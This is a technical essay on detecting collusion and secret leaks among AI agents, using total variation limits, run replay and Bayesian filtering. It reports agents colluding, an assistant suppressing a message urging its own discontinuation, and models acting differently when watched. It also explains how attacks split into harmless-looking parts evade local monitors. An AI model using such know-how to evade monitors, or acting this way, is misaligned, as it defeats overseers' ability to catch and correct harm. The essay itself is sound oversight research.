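Some events leave no trace when they happen but can be detected later. Control engineers call this property diagnosability, a concept Meera Sampath and colleagues introduced in 1995 for systems with a single observer. *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1996) applied it to models of two heating and cooling systems, only one of which was diagnosable.

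A system is diagnosable for an event if, in every history where the event occurs, the observer eventually knows that it has occurred. The observer knows this once every history that fits the observations so far contains the event. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), illustrates the definition with four small systems, shown below with log entries in place of the original symbols. Each system writes "ok" at every step as long as nothing goes wrong. At some step, an error may occur that the log cannot record directly.

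| System | What the log shows if the error occurs | When the observer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "ok" at that step and the next, then "retry" for ever | Two steps after the error |
| 2 | "ok" for ever | Never |
| 3 | A blank at the step of the error, then "ok" for ever | At once |
| 4 | "ok" for any finite number of steps, then "retry" for ever | Eventually, with no limit on the delay |

System 2 is the only one that is not diagnosable. In system 3, the observer has to count steps to notice the blank. If the logging software skips blank entries to save space, system 3 produces the same log as system 2, and the error becomes undetectable. An overseer who wants to draw conclusions from silence should therefore have each agent or channel write an entry at fixed intervals, even when there is nothing to report.

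System 4 is diagnosable by the definition, but this may not help an overseer who has to act in time. The firm's agents vote after four rounds. If collusion only becomes apparent when the invoices arrive, the evidence is still useful to an investigator but comes too late for the monitor to stop the purchase. An overseer therefore needs a limit on the detection delay that is shorter than the time the harm takes to occur.

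With several observers, someone also has to combine their findings. *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems* (2022) defines a version of the problem in which each observer receives only its own events and a fusion rule turns their separate outputs into one verdict within a fixed number of steps of the fault. The rule can use only what the observers pass on, so if each one reduces its log to "alarm" or "no alarm", a pattern that links two logs may be lost.

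Agents who want to hide something need the opposite property, opacity. In Bollig's definition, an event is opaque if the observer can never know that it has occurred. Many real systems would be neither diagnosable nor opaque. For example, the firm's logs might reveal some cases of collusion but never others.

Engineers can check diagnosability before a system runs, but they need a model that lists everything the system can do. Nobody has such a model for agents that write free text. Exact matches between harmful and harmless histories are also rare in free text, because even two honest discussions of the same purchase differ in wording. So the overseer has to compare how likely each observation is with and without the harm.

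### Total variation distance

Let $P$ be the distribution of observations in harmful cases and $Q$ the distribution in harmless ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A)-Q(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A monitor that always gives the same answer to the same observation is just a set $A$ of observations that raise an alarm. Its recall is $P(A)$ and its false-alarm rate is $Q(A)$, so

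$$\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate} = P(A)-Q(A) \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The limit also holds for a randomized monitor. If it raises an alarm on $x$ with probability $\phi(x)$, its alarm rates under $P$ and $Q$ differ by $\sum_x \phi(x)\,(P(x)-Q(x))$. This sum is largest when $\phi(x)$ is 1 wherever $P(x)$ is greater than $Q(x)$ and 0 elsewhere, and its maximum is the total variation distance. A monitor cannot exceed this maximum even with more computing power or training data.

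In the purchase example, agents 4 and 5 both argue for B in the same round in 60% of collusive discussions and 20% of honest ones. If the monitor records only whether this happens, the distance is 0.4. Raising an alarm whenever it does gives 60% recall and 20% false alarms, which reaches the limit. If the firm can tolerate only 5% false alarms, the inequality allows recall of up to 45%, but the monitor achieves only 15% because it has just one signal and must ignore three quarters of the cases where that signal appears. The distance limits recall at every false-alarm rate, but a monitor can usually reach that limit at only one rate.

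Processing the log can't increase the distance, because a monitor with the original log could do the same processing and then apply any alarm rule that works on a summary, a translation or a decoded version. Adding a second log can't reduce the distance, because the monitor could ignore the second log.

### Two agents and a coin

Suppose two agents each post the result of a fair coin flip in every round. Honest agents flip independently, while colluding agents coordinate so that their flips always match.

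For a monitor that reads only one agent, all sequences of heads and tails are equally likely after any number of rounds, whether or not the agents are colluding. The distance between the two distributions is 0, so the monitor can do no better than guess.

With a joint view, the monitor can compare the two. Honest agents produce each of the four possible pairs with probability 1/4. Colluding agents produce two heads or two tails with probability 1/2 each, and never a mixed pair. The distance after one round is

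$$\frac{1}{2}\left(2\left|\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{4}\right| + 2\left|0-\frac{1}{4}\right|\right) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

After $T$ rounds, the best rule is to raise an alarm if every flip has matched. Every flip matches with probability 1 if the agents are colluding and $2^{-T}$ if they are honest, so the distance is $1-2^{-T}$.

| Rounds | Distance, one agent | Distance, both agents | False-alarm rate of the best rule |
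|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.875 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.97 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.1% |

An overseer using the joint view needs more rounds when it doesn't know which pair to suspect. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, and after five rounds, about 38 honest pairs will have matched every time by luck. After ten rounds, about one will have, and after twenty, almost certainly none.

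A view of pairs can also be too narrow. Suppose agents 1 and 2 flip honestly, and agent 3 posts heads if their flips match and tails if they don't. Any two of the three agents look independent, and the distance for every pair is 0, so only a monitor that reads all three can find the pattern. The same construction works for any number of agents if the last agent's post depends on all the others. The overseer can detect such a coalition only if the view includes every member, and at 90% coverage the probability of that was 0.66 for four agents.

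### When every part looks harmless

*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) applies the limit from the toy coin example to agents that each produce one part of a harmful program, which a final agent then assembles and runs. The paper defines two conditions.

An attack is locally benign if each part is harmless as it appears in the view, while the assembled whole is harmful. Let $x_1,\dots,x_K$ be the parts, $C$ the assembly, and $h$ a judgement that is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Then

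$$h(v(x_i)) = 0 \text{ for every } i, \qquad h(C(x_1,\dots,x_K)) = 1.$$

An attack is $\varepsilon$-locally indistinguishable if, at every position, the total variation distance between what is visible during the attack and what is visible during ordinary work is at most $\varepsilon$. Hu and Wang's Proposition 1 applies the earlier limit to a monitor that reads one position at a time, and shows that the monitor's recall can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most $\varepsilon$.

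The first condition does not imply the second. A polite notice about a password reset is harmless in itself, but in a team that writes sales brochures it would be unusual enough for a monitor to pick out, so the distance would be large. The distance could be close to 0 in an IT department that sends such notices every week. A local monitor's chance of detecting an attack depends as much on the ordinary work around the attack as on the attack itself.

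The same reasoning limits AUROC. At any false-alarm rate $u$, recall is at most $u + \mathrm{TV}$ and never more than 1. Adding up over all values of $u$ gives

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}^2.$$

A distance of 0.1 therefore keeps AUROC below 0.6. Hu and Wang point out that a high AUROC proves that the distance is large, but an AUROC near 0.5 may just mean that the monitor is poor.

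### Raising an alarm if any part is suspicious

An overseer might hope to make up for weak evidence by checking every part and raising an alarm if any check fails. If the check on part $i$ has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha_i$ and the distance at that position is $\mathrm{TV}_i$, Hu and Wang show that

$$\text{recall} \le \sum_i \alpha_i + \sum_i \mathrm{TV}_i.$$

This holds because the chance that at least one check fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, and each of those is at most $\alpha_i + \mathrm{TV}_i$ by Proposition 1. When the distances $\mathrm{TV}_i$ are tiny, high recall therefore requires large values of $\alpha_i$, which means many false alarms.

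The firm's agents write 20 messages per purchase. If the check on each message has a false-alarm rate of 5% and the checks err independently, then $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, of honest purchases raise at least one alarm. To keep the rate for whole purchases at 5%, the firm would have to lower the false-alarm rate of each check to about 0.26%.

The rule can even flag honest agents more often than colluding ones. In the example of the two agents with coins, suppose the monitor flags every head. Honest pairs raise an alarm in 75% of rounds, because at least one of the two flips comes up heads that often. Colluding pairs do so in only 50%, because their flips always match. Combining the separate alarms loses the only information that matters, whether the flips match. Hu and Wang's limit does not apply to a monitor that scores the parts together.

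### What happened in the experiments

Hu and Wang's main experiment keeps the assembled attack fixed and varies how much of it a single part reveals. They compare three monitors. One follows data from untrusted sources to sensitive destinations, one looks for statistical anomalies in each part, and one has a joint view. The table shows AUROC.

| What a single part gives away | Data-path check | One part at a time | Joint view |
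|---|---|---|---|
| A visible data path | 1.000 | 0.86–0.87 | 1.000 |
| No visible path, but odd-looking text | 0.500 | 0.92–1.00 | 1.000 |
| Little, as the text looks largely ordinary | 0.500 | 0.60–0.71 | 1.000 |

Dividing the attack into parts defeated the local monitors only when the individual parts showed no signs of the attack. In the hardest case, the monitor that read one part at a time caught only 2–3% of attacks, even when Hu and Wang allowed it a 10% false-alarm rate. The perfect scores in the last column confirm only that the whole attack could still be recovered from its parts, because Hu and Wang planted a marker that identified which parts belonged together.

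A further test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools. It comes with a trained detector for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). The detector reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 on attacks that were simply divided into parts. By the formula above, even the lower figure implies a distance of at least 0.4. When the parts were locally benign, the detector's AUROC fell to about 0.50, and its average score was 0.046 for attacks and 0.049 for harmless outputs. Running it on the parts joined end to end also gave about 0.50. A monitor that scored how well the parts could be grouped and ordered into one object reached an AUROC of 1.000.

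That monitor looked for a specific kind of structure. Hu and Wang also tested whether a monitor could work without a marker or examples of attacks. They trained one only on harmless traffic and had it score the combined text for signs of program code. Its mean AUROC was 0.874, so it ranks cases well, but it would make a poor alarm because it caught only 25% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If one task in a hundred were an attack, 10,000 tasks would produce 25 correct alarms and 495 false ones. A version trained on other variants of the attack reached an AUROC of 1.000.

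The signal also depended on the kind of work the agents were doing. When the harmless traffic included real programming, a monitor that looked for code structure fell to an AUROC of 0.090, because the harmless code looked more like code than the attack did. A company whose agents routinely write software could not rely on this monitor. The strict version of the monitor scored 0.956 when the harmful content was a program, but 0.406 when it was a written instruction.

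Hu and Wang ran the locally benign attack on four language models, 50 times each. It succeeded in 58% to 100% of runs, and the local monitors did not change those rates. A gate that decoded the combined parts before they ran blocked every attack, though with only 50 runs per model, the true success rate for each could still be as high as 7%. Hu and Wang had given the gate the encoding, and they describe it as a ceiling on what is possible rather than a deployable defence.

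The main experiments used three parts, a single session and one kind of harmful program. They don't cover agents that persuade each other of something false, or a leak that happens over several days. Proposition 1 applies to those cases too, but the size of the distances in them is unknown.

### Would a stronger monitor solve the problem?

A sceptic could say that these findings apply only to weak monitors, and some of Hu and Wang's own results support that. On the test bed where the statistical monitor scored at chance on single parts, a simple check for program code scored 1.000, so the local view contained evidence that the statistical monitor had not used.

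Another of their tests varied the number of parts. With two, three or five parts, the monitor that read one part at a time caught no attacks and had an AUROC of 0.000, meaning that every attack scored lower than every harmless case. Reversing the scale would have separated the two perfectly on that data, but the overseer would have had to know in advance to do this. With ten parts, the scale did not need reversing, and the monitor had an AUROC of 0.972 and caught 90% of attacks. The attacks still left a strong trace, since a distance of 0 cannot produce results like these.

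A joint view can also contain evidence that a monitor fails to detect. One monitor had all the parts but not the encoding, and it blocked none of 50 attacks. The AgentDojo detector blocked 10 when it read the full record. Hu and Wang also asked a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to reconstruct the hidden content without the encoding, and its reconstructions led to 6 blocks. The gate that had the encoding blocked all 50. Decoding only processes the text, so it cannot have increased the distance, and the trace must already have been in the undecoded text. DeepSeek's initial judgments also suggest this, since it marked 76% of the attacks as suspicious but only 34% of the harmless runs, a gap of 42 percentage points. A false-alarm rate of 34% is far too high for blocking, but it might be acceptable for choosing which runs to examine further.

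A stronger monitor could therefore help an overseer a lot in cases like these. *Multi-Agent AI Control* (Makins, Angelini and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that monitoring agents one by one catches less as more of them share a harmful task, and that a stronger monitor cut undetected successes more than tenfold but still missed some. A stronger monitor doesn't help when the distance really is 0, as with one agent's coin flips. It may also help very little if the agents share a secret encoding and keep changing it, because the overseer then faces a mixture of all the encodings they might be using, which could look much like ordinary text.

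Real harms that work through something the overseer can observe probably don't often come close to a distance of 0, because a large average effect on a visible result leaves a statistical trace. For example, if collusion between agents 4 and 5 raises B's chance of winning from 30% to 50%, it also changes the distribution of the votes, which are in the view. The change in B's chance of winning is enough to put the distance at 0.2 or more.

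The trace may still be too faint to act on. If the monitor sees only the result of the vote, flagging every win for B catches half of the collusive purchases but also flags 30% of the honest ones. Reaching 95% recall with 5% false alarms would take around 60 comparable purchases, or 30 years for a firm that buys computers twice a year. The firm would also have to know that B wins 30% of the time when nobody colludes. The leak of A's bid is even harder to detect, because the harm depends on what agent 4 told B, and there may be nothing in the view that depends on it.

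### Running the test in practice

The overseer can't calculate the distance for real agents, but it can estimate a lower bound. It stages harmful and harmless cases, trains the best monitor it can on some of them, and tests that monitor on the rest. If the monitor flags 60% of the harmful test cases and 10% of the harmless ones, the distance is at least about 0.5 for the kinds of harm the overseer staged.

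Staging more cases makes the score more precise. With 20 collusive purchases and 1,000 honest ones, a monitor that guesses at random will score an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.63 in 95% of tests, so a score of 0.60 would be very little evidence that the monitor does better than guessing. With 200 collusive purchases, the range narrows to between 0.46 and 0.54.

A high score can also mislead. On R-Judge, a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, Hu and Wang trained a classifier only on the length of each record. It reached an AUROC of 0.940, but fell to 0.500 on attacks that matched harmless records in length. The firm should therefore match its staged collusive discussions to its honest ones in length, products and suppliers.

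If the score is low, the firm can repeat the test with one more log in the view. Suppose the monitor scores 0.55 on the shared channel and 0.95 once it can also read the private channel. The private channel clearly contains strong evidence, and the firm would probably gain more from logging it than from using a stronger monitor on the shared channel. If the score stays at 0.55, the firm learns less, because the monitor may be unable to use what it reads, or the evidence may be in a log the firm has not tried.

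## Detecting harms that appear only when runs are compared

Suppose the firm starts logging what its agents send to suppliers. The log shows that agent 4 told supplier B that an offer between €45,000 and €50,000 would be competitive. Supplier A's confidential bid was €48,000. Agent 4 could have taken the range from A's bid or worked it out from public list prices, and the message might be the same either way. To find out, the firm can run the purchase again with A's bid changed to €58,000 and everything else the same. If agent 4 now suggests €55,000 to €60,000, A's bid probably influenced what it told B. Neither message would show this without the other to compare it with.

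### Rules about pairs of runs

Most rules apply to one run at a time. If the firm forbids its agents to email suppliers after a deadline, a single log can prove that an agent broke the rule. A hyperproperty is instead a condition on a set of runs. It is a 2-safety hyperproperty if two finite runs are enough to prove any violation. The classic example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what outsiders can observe.

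Some questions are about 2-safety hyperproperties, which are checked by comparing pairs of runs. One is whether agent 4 would have given B the same advice if agent 1's private information had been different. Another is whether an agent would have acted differently if it had thought that nobody was watching.

Strict noninterference would stop agent 4 from using any private information, which is often impractical. The firm may not mind B learning that a competing bid exists, as long as B doesn't learn the amount. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, allow for such exceptions with a condition on every two runs $t$ and $t'$:

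$$\text{low}(t)=\text{low}(t') \text{ and } D(\text{hi}(t))=D(\text{hi}(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\text{obs}(t))=\alpha(\text{obs}(t')).$$

Here $\text{low}$ is the task and other open information, $\text{hi}$ is the private information, and $\text{obs}$ is what the agent discloses. The function $D$ selects the private information that the agent may use, and $\alpha$ selects the parts of the disclosure that matter. For the firm, $D$ would keep the fact that A has made a bid, and $\alpha$ would keep the price range but drop the greeting. Two runs that match on everything agent 4 may use must then have the same price range.

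A single run always meets this condition because it is consistent with itself. Pandey and colleagues prove that, as a result, no monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can detect any violation, however capable the monitor is.

Real monitors do raise false alarms, though, and one run can still hint at a violation. In *Indistinguishable Agents*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a small language model shop for users whose messages included private facts that the purchase didn't require. Each task had two versions that differed only in those facts. In one pair, the user mentioned a collapsed pension fund in one version and a small side business in the other. A second model was given the shop's view of one run, along with both versions of the facts, and guessed which version the run had used. It was right about 78% of the time. Even in runs where a judge had found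 no disclosure, it was right 61% to 65% of the time, depending on the agent's prompt. In those runs the agent had replaced the facts with vaguer phrases, such as saying the customer "is going through a personal transition".

The firm could similarly check whether agent 4's message fits A's real bid better than it fits an invented bid. A better fit would justify a closer look, but a message based on an honest estimate from list prices might fit the real bid just as well.

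### How well monitors use a single run

Xu measures how much of the evidence in a single run language models actually use. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that the monitor lets through, so guessing scores 50%. Since recall can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between harmful and harmless records, balanced accuracy (BA) has a limit too:

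$$\text{BA} \le \frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}.$$

A monitor can fall short of 100% for different reasons, and Xu splits the shortfall into three parts:

$$1-\text{BA} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{TV})}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{TV}-\text{TV}_H)}_{\text{knowledge}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\text{TV}_H)-\text{BA}}_{\text{utilisation}}.$$

$\text{TV}_H$ is the largest gap between recall and false-alarm rate that the monitor could reach with the rules its knowledge allows. Say the distance is 0.6, $\text{TV}_H$ is 0.4 and the monitor scores 60%. Of the missing 40 points, 20 are irreducible without a different view. The monitor loses another 10 because it lacks knowledge, such as which prices are normal, and the last 10 because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. Better instructions might recover those last 10.

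To measure these parts, Xu built test cases with a known distance. In each of 40 domains, a user of a shared service asks for one item of personal data, and the assistant gives either that user's value or, in a leak, another customer's. Each domain has four interchangeable values. Xu drew two at random and flipped a coin to decide which belonged to the user, so leaked and correct answers look the same on average and the distance is exactly 0. To raise the distance, Xu replaced a chosen share of the leaked values with values of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. The distance then equals that share.

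Nine language models judged the responses. At a distance of 0 they scored about 50%, which is the best any monitor can do. At a distance of 1, where every leak is a value of the wrong kind, they averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. A 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the requested field scored 100%. The models surely have the knowledge to tell a blood group from an address, so Xu attributes the whole 39-point gap to utilisation, meaning a failure to use that knowledge. In a control test, only someone who knew how Xu had drawn the values could recognise the leaks. The models scored 49.8%, and that shortfall was due entirely to missing knowledge.

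The original instructions only asked the models whether the response was safe to release. When Xu added a rule to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. At a distance of 0, the same rule made no real difference, as the limit implies. The 60.9% is therefore partly due to vague instructions, which an overseer can improve with little effort.

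### Imagining a second run and executing one

If the distance is 0, the monitor needs a second run. Xu told the models to imagine how the assistant would have answered if the other customer's data had been different, and to block the response if the two answers differed. Xu also executed the second run and showed the models both answers. In a further test, Xu gave them the user's correct value. The table shows the average balanced accuracy.

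| What the monitor has | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining the second run |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the correct value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

The imagined run was useless because the models couldn't know what the real one would contain. They usually repeated the value they had already seen, and their guess matched the real second answer 1.2% of the time. When Xu let them reply that they couldn't verify a case, which was the only correct reply, they gave that reply in 12.6% of cases.

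Even with the executed run, the models needed to be told how to use it. A rule telling them to block the response if the stated value changed added 24 points. Ordinary code could apply the same rule, so an overseer who can extract the value reliably should probably use code for the comparison.

The single-run results held up in other tests, but the benefit of a second run varied. One test concerned sycophancy, where a model's verdict on a claim follows the opinion of the person asking. Models given two runs and a rule averaged 83.9%, with individual scores ranging from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%). As sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of seven models lost up to 39 points, while the other five held steady or improved. An overseer therefore has to test this kind of monitor on the property and session length it will be used for.

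### How far to trust these results

Xu's paper is a single-author preprint, and most of its cases are short synthetic exchanges. One test used a real bug in server software that delivered one customer's cached data to another. Comparing two runs with a rule worked there too, but the result is 92.6% in the main text and 91.1% in the appendix, and the two describe different pairs of runs. The most capable models in the study, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were well behind the leading models of 2026. The newer models might use the evidence in a single run better, but they couldn't do better at a distance of 0.

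In an earlier version of the benchmark, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand, and two leading language models approved all 40 domains as impossible to judge from one run. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance by distrusting large values without reading the request. Xu rebuilt the test with random draws, and three of the original findings no longer held. One was that models given the correct value scored 90% without a rule. The corrected figure is the 68.2% in the table.

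The correction makes the current results more credible, because the random draw provably guarantees the distance of 0. It also shows how easily a firm could fool itself with staged leaks. If the firm invents all of A's alternative bids and makes them round numbers, a monitor may learn to recognise round numbers. Xu's study took about 27,000 model calls and cost about $6, so other researchers could easily repeat it.

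### Approving actions one at a time

Many companies protect their agents with a guard that approves or blocks each tool call separately. Pandey and colleagues show that a series of approved actions can still break the overall policy. In their main example, an assistant is allowed to tell coworkers when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The same slots are free in two runs, but the assistant offers slot 10 when one busy slot holds an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it holds a confidential interview. Every step is permitted in both runs, but the offer depends on why the user is busy.

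Nine language models newer than Xu's, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each acted as a guard in 30 trials. Eight never blocked a step in the calendar example. The ninth did so in 3 trials, and also in 1 trial where nothing leaked. All nine blocked an openly forbidden action every time, so they weren't simply lenient. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the pair in all 30 trials and one did so in 17. When they saw only one run at a time, the newer models were no better than the older ones at detecting a leak that only a comparison can reveal.

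Some harms build up within one run and can be detected without comparing runs. In 22 of 60 runs, an agent running on Qwen3-30B shared more of a calendar in total than its user had agreed to, although each disclosure was acceptable by itself. A guard that compared each action with the agent's purpose reduced this only to 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total of what the agent had shared prevented all the oversharing and blocked none of the harmless runs. The overseer should check whether a harm builds up within one run before doing second runs for comparison.

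Pandey and colleagues surveyed six published guards and found that none compares runs, though they judged the guards by their designs and didn't run the code. Other guards do compare runs, but to detect prompt injection. *MELON* (2025) runs the agent again with a neutral prompt in place of the user's task, and treats similar tool calls in both runs as a sign of attack. *AttriGuard* (2026) checks each action against those of a parallel "shadow" agent. Guards can therefore feasibly use a second run during operation, at least for this kind of attack.

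Pandey and colleagues leave a designer three ways to detect a dependence on secrets: accept false alarms, audit samples of runs later, or compare runs during operation. The designer can also prevent the dependence by having each agent write its messages using only information it is allowed to use. For the firm, this would mean keeping A's bid out of the workspace that agent 4 reads, which would probably take fewer resources than any monitor.

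### Replay when the agents behave randomly

A difference between two runs may be due to chance rather than a leak, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Agent 4 might suggest a different range on a second run even if A's bid is the same. The firm therefore has to compare how often each answer occurs for each bid, and no finite number of runs gives certainty if both bids can produce the same answers.

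The number of runs the firm needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose agent 4 suggests a price below €50,000 in half of the runs with one bid and in 60% of the runs with the other. The random error in a frequency estimated from $k$ runs shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. To detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$, the firm needs this error to be small compared with $\varepsilon$, so $k$ must grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Xu proves that no method can do fundamentally better. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a recall of 90%, the 10-point effect requires about 420 runs with each bid. An effect of 20 points requires about 100, and one of 5 points about 1,700.

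Replay needs far fewer runs to detect an agent that copies a secret than one that the secret only slightly influences. If an assistant always states another customer's value, and that value is drawn anew from four possibilities in each run, the leak stays hidden only when every run draws the same value. The chance of that is 25% with two runs, 1.6% with four and almost zero with eight. In Xu's tests, models that compared the stated value across runs scored 88.4%, 99.3% and 99.8% respectively, very close to the theoretical values.

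Details that have nothing to do with the secret can also change what agents do. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) ran a security benchmark twice, changing only a number that Python uses to arrange unordered lists. This altered the order of the agents' tools, and up to 17% of one agent's test results changed. When seven language models judged proposed actions, presenting the same evidence in a different order changed between 17% and 91% of decisions for six of them. If the firm's workspace sorts bids by price, changing A's bid may change the order of the files, and the new order alone could change agent 4's message.

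The firm should therefore fix such details and repeat the purchase with nothing changed, to measure how much the answers normally vary. If changing the bid produces more disagreement than this, the bid has an effect. But the bid can also have an effect without producing more disagreement. In the example with 50% and 60%, a run with one bid and a run with the other will disagree half the time, but so will two runs with the first bid. Counting disagreements would miss the effect, while comparing the two frequencies would find it given enough runs.

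### Which parts of a response to compare

Many details of an agent's response might carry a secret, such as the price range, a delivery date or a product that the agent happens to mention. Xu calls each of these details a channel, and a single message can contain several. In one experiment, the leak could appear either in the field the user requested or in a detail mentioned in passing. Monitors that compared only the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks in that field and 1.4% of leaks in the passing detail, and flagged 0.9% of clean traffic. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the passing detail but flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

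A theorem in Xu's paper explains why the choice is so hard. Suppose a leak appears in exactly one channel, and the monitor compares a set $S$ of channels across two runs and raises an alarm if any of them differs. Let $P_S$ be the probability that the leak falls inside $S$, and $\beta_S$ the probability that no channel in $S$ varies harmlessly. The false-alarm rate is $1-\beta_S$. The monitor misses a leak only if it falls outside $S$ and nothing in $S$ varies, so recall is $1-(1-P_S)\beta_S$. Averaging recall with the share of clean cases that pass gives

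$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1-(1-P_S)\beta_S+\beta_S\right] = \frac{1}{2}(1+P_S\,\beta_S).$$

Suppose there are ten channels, each equally likely to carry the leak, and each varies harmlessly with probability $q$, independently of the others. If the monitor compares $s$ of them, then $P_S = s/10$ and $\beta_S = (1-q)^s$.

| Channels compared | Balanced accuracy if each varies 20% of the time | If each varies 2% of the time |
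|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| 4 | 58.2% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 58.2% | 72.6% |
| 10 | 55.4% | 90.9% |

With 20% variation, the monitor reaches at most about 58%, by comparing four or five channels. Comparing more catches more leaks but adds too many false alarms. With 2% variation, it does best by comparing all ten, and reaches about 91%. Reducing harmless variation therefore helps much more than choosing the channels well. The firm could do this by comparing the suggested price as a number and ignoring the sentence around it.

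The 91% still includes a false-alarm rate of 18%. If one purchase in a hundred leaked A's bid, the firm would face about 18 false alarms for each real one. But the theorem assumes a crude monitor that compares one pair of runs and flags any difference. With many runs, a monitor could estimate how much each channel normally varies and flag only larger variation, but it would then need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs for every channel.

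Comparing the wrong thing can also produce a convincing false result. When Pandey and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked calendar secrets, their first analysis found a statistically significant signal. But both versions of the task had offered the same slots, and the analysis had picked up a word that happened to vary in the phrasing. After correcting this, they found no leak in 80 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

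### Recreating the conditions of a run

Replay also requires the overseer to recreate the situation. The firm can restart its own agents but not supplier B's, and it can't send B a second, fictitious request, so it would have to simulate B's replies. Errors in the simulation could look like effects of the secret or hide real ones.

OpenAI researchers met a similar problem on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next response in real ChatGPT conversations to predict how often it would misbehave after release. Their predictions were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst was for a misbehaviour called calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute their largest errors mainly to differences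 between the replay and the real environment, including its tools. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the environment.

### Whether agents behave differently when watched

To test whether being watched affects an agent's behavior, the overseer gives it the same task twice but changes what it believes about oversight. The overseer has to record both runs, so the agent is never actually unobserved. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) defines the "Safety Validity Gap" for such comparisons as the difference in a safety measure, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, between two matched situations that differ in how much they look like a test.

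In the largest relevant experiment, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (*Propensity Inference*, 2026) collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 settings. In one setting, an assistant that picked out important Slack messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. The researchers independently varied twelve features, including whether humans would review the agent's actions. Giving the agent a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with what people wanted, usually had the expected effect on misbehaviour. The prospect of human review had a large effect less often, and the direction of the effect was less consistent.

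This is some evidence against the idea that these models generally behave well only under review. But some models said in their reasoning that they were being tested, and a model that suspects a test in both conditions may behave the same way in both. The settings were also artificial, because Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted them until misbehaviour was common enough to study. Replaying real work would make the test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues found that models treated replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as they did real ones, and far less often than they did traditional evaluations.

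The overseer also has to compare what agents do and ignore differences in style. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between agents and varied what the agents were told about who was observing. The agents' vocabulary grew more varied over a debate when they were told of active monitoring than when they were told only of an audience. A monitor that compared the texts word for word would register this as a change under observation, although no agent had done anything harmful.

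## Inferring hidden states and hidden coalitions

Even if collusion leaves a trace, a single observation is rarely enough to tell whether agents are colluding. The firm's monitor may record agents 4 and 5 raising the same objection to supplier A in the same round, but honest agents sometimes do that too. The overseer has to combine such signs over several rounds, work out which agents they implicate, and allow for the rounds and agents that the monitor missed.

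### Updating a belief after each round

A Bayesian filter revises the belief after every round, as the robot in the corridor did after every move. It starts from a prior, the probability before any evidence, and then repeats two steps. The prediction step adjusts the belief because the hidden state may have changed since the last round, and the update step revises it using what the monitor has just seen.

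Suppose 1% of pairs like agents 4 and 5 coordinate against the firm, and the shared objection appears in 30% of coordinated rounds and 5% of others. The update is easiest in odds, the probability of coordination divided by the probability of no coordination. A round with the sign multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.05 = 6, and a round without it multiplies them by 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74. The prior odds are 1 to 99. If the monitor sees the sequence sign, none, sign, sign, the odds become

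$$\frac{1}{99}\times 6\times 0.74\times 6\times 6\approx 1.6,$$

which is a probability of 62%.

| Round | What the monitor sees | Belief if the pair never changes | Belief if the pair may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | Nothing | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | Sign | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 2 | No sign | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| 3 | Sign | 21% | 16% |
| 4 | Sign | 62% | 47% |

The third column assumes that the pair either coordinates throughout or not at all, so the prediction step changes nothing. In the last column, an honest pair starts to coordinate between two rounds with a probability of 0.2%, and a coordinating pair stops with a probability of 19.8%. For a belief $b$, the prediction is then

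$$b^- = 0.802\,b + 0.002\,(1-b) = 0.8\,b + 0.002.$$

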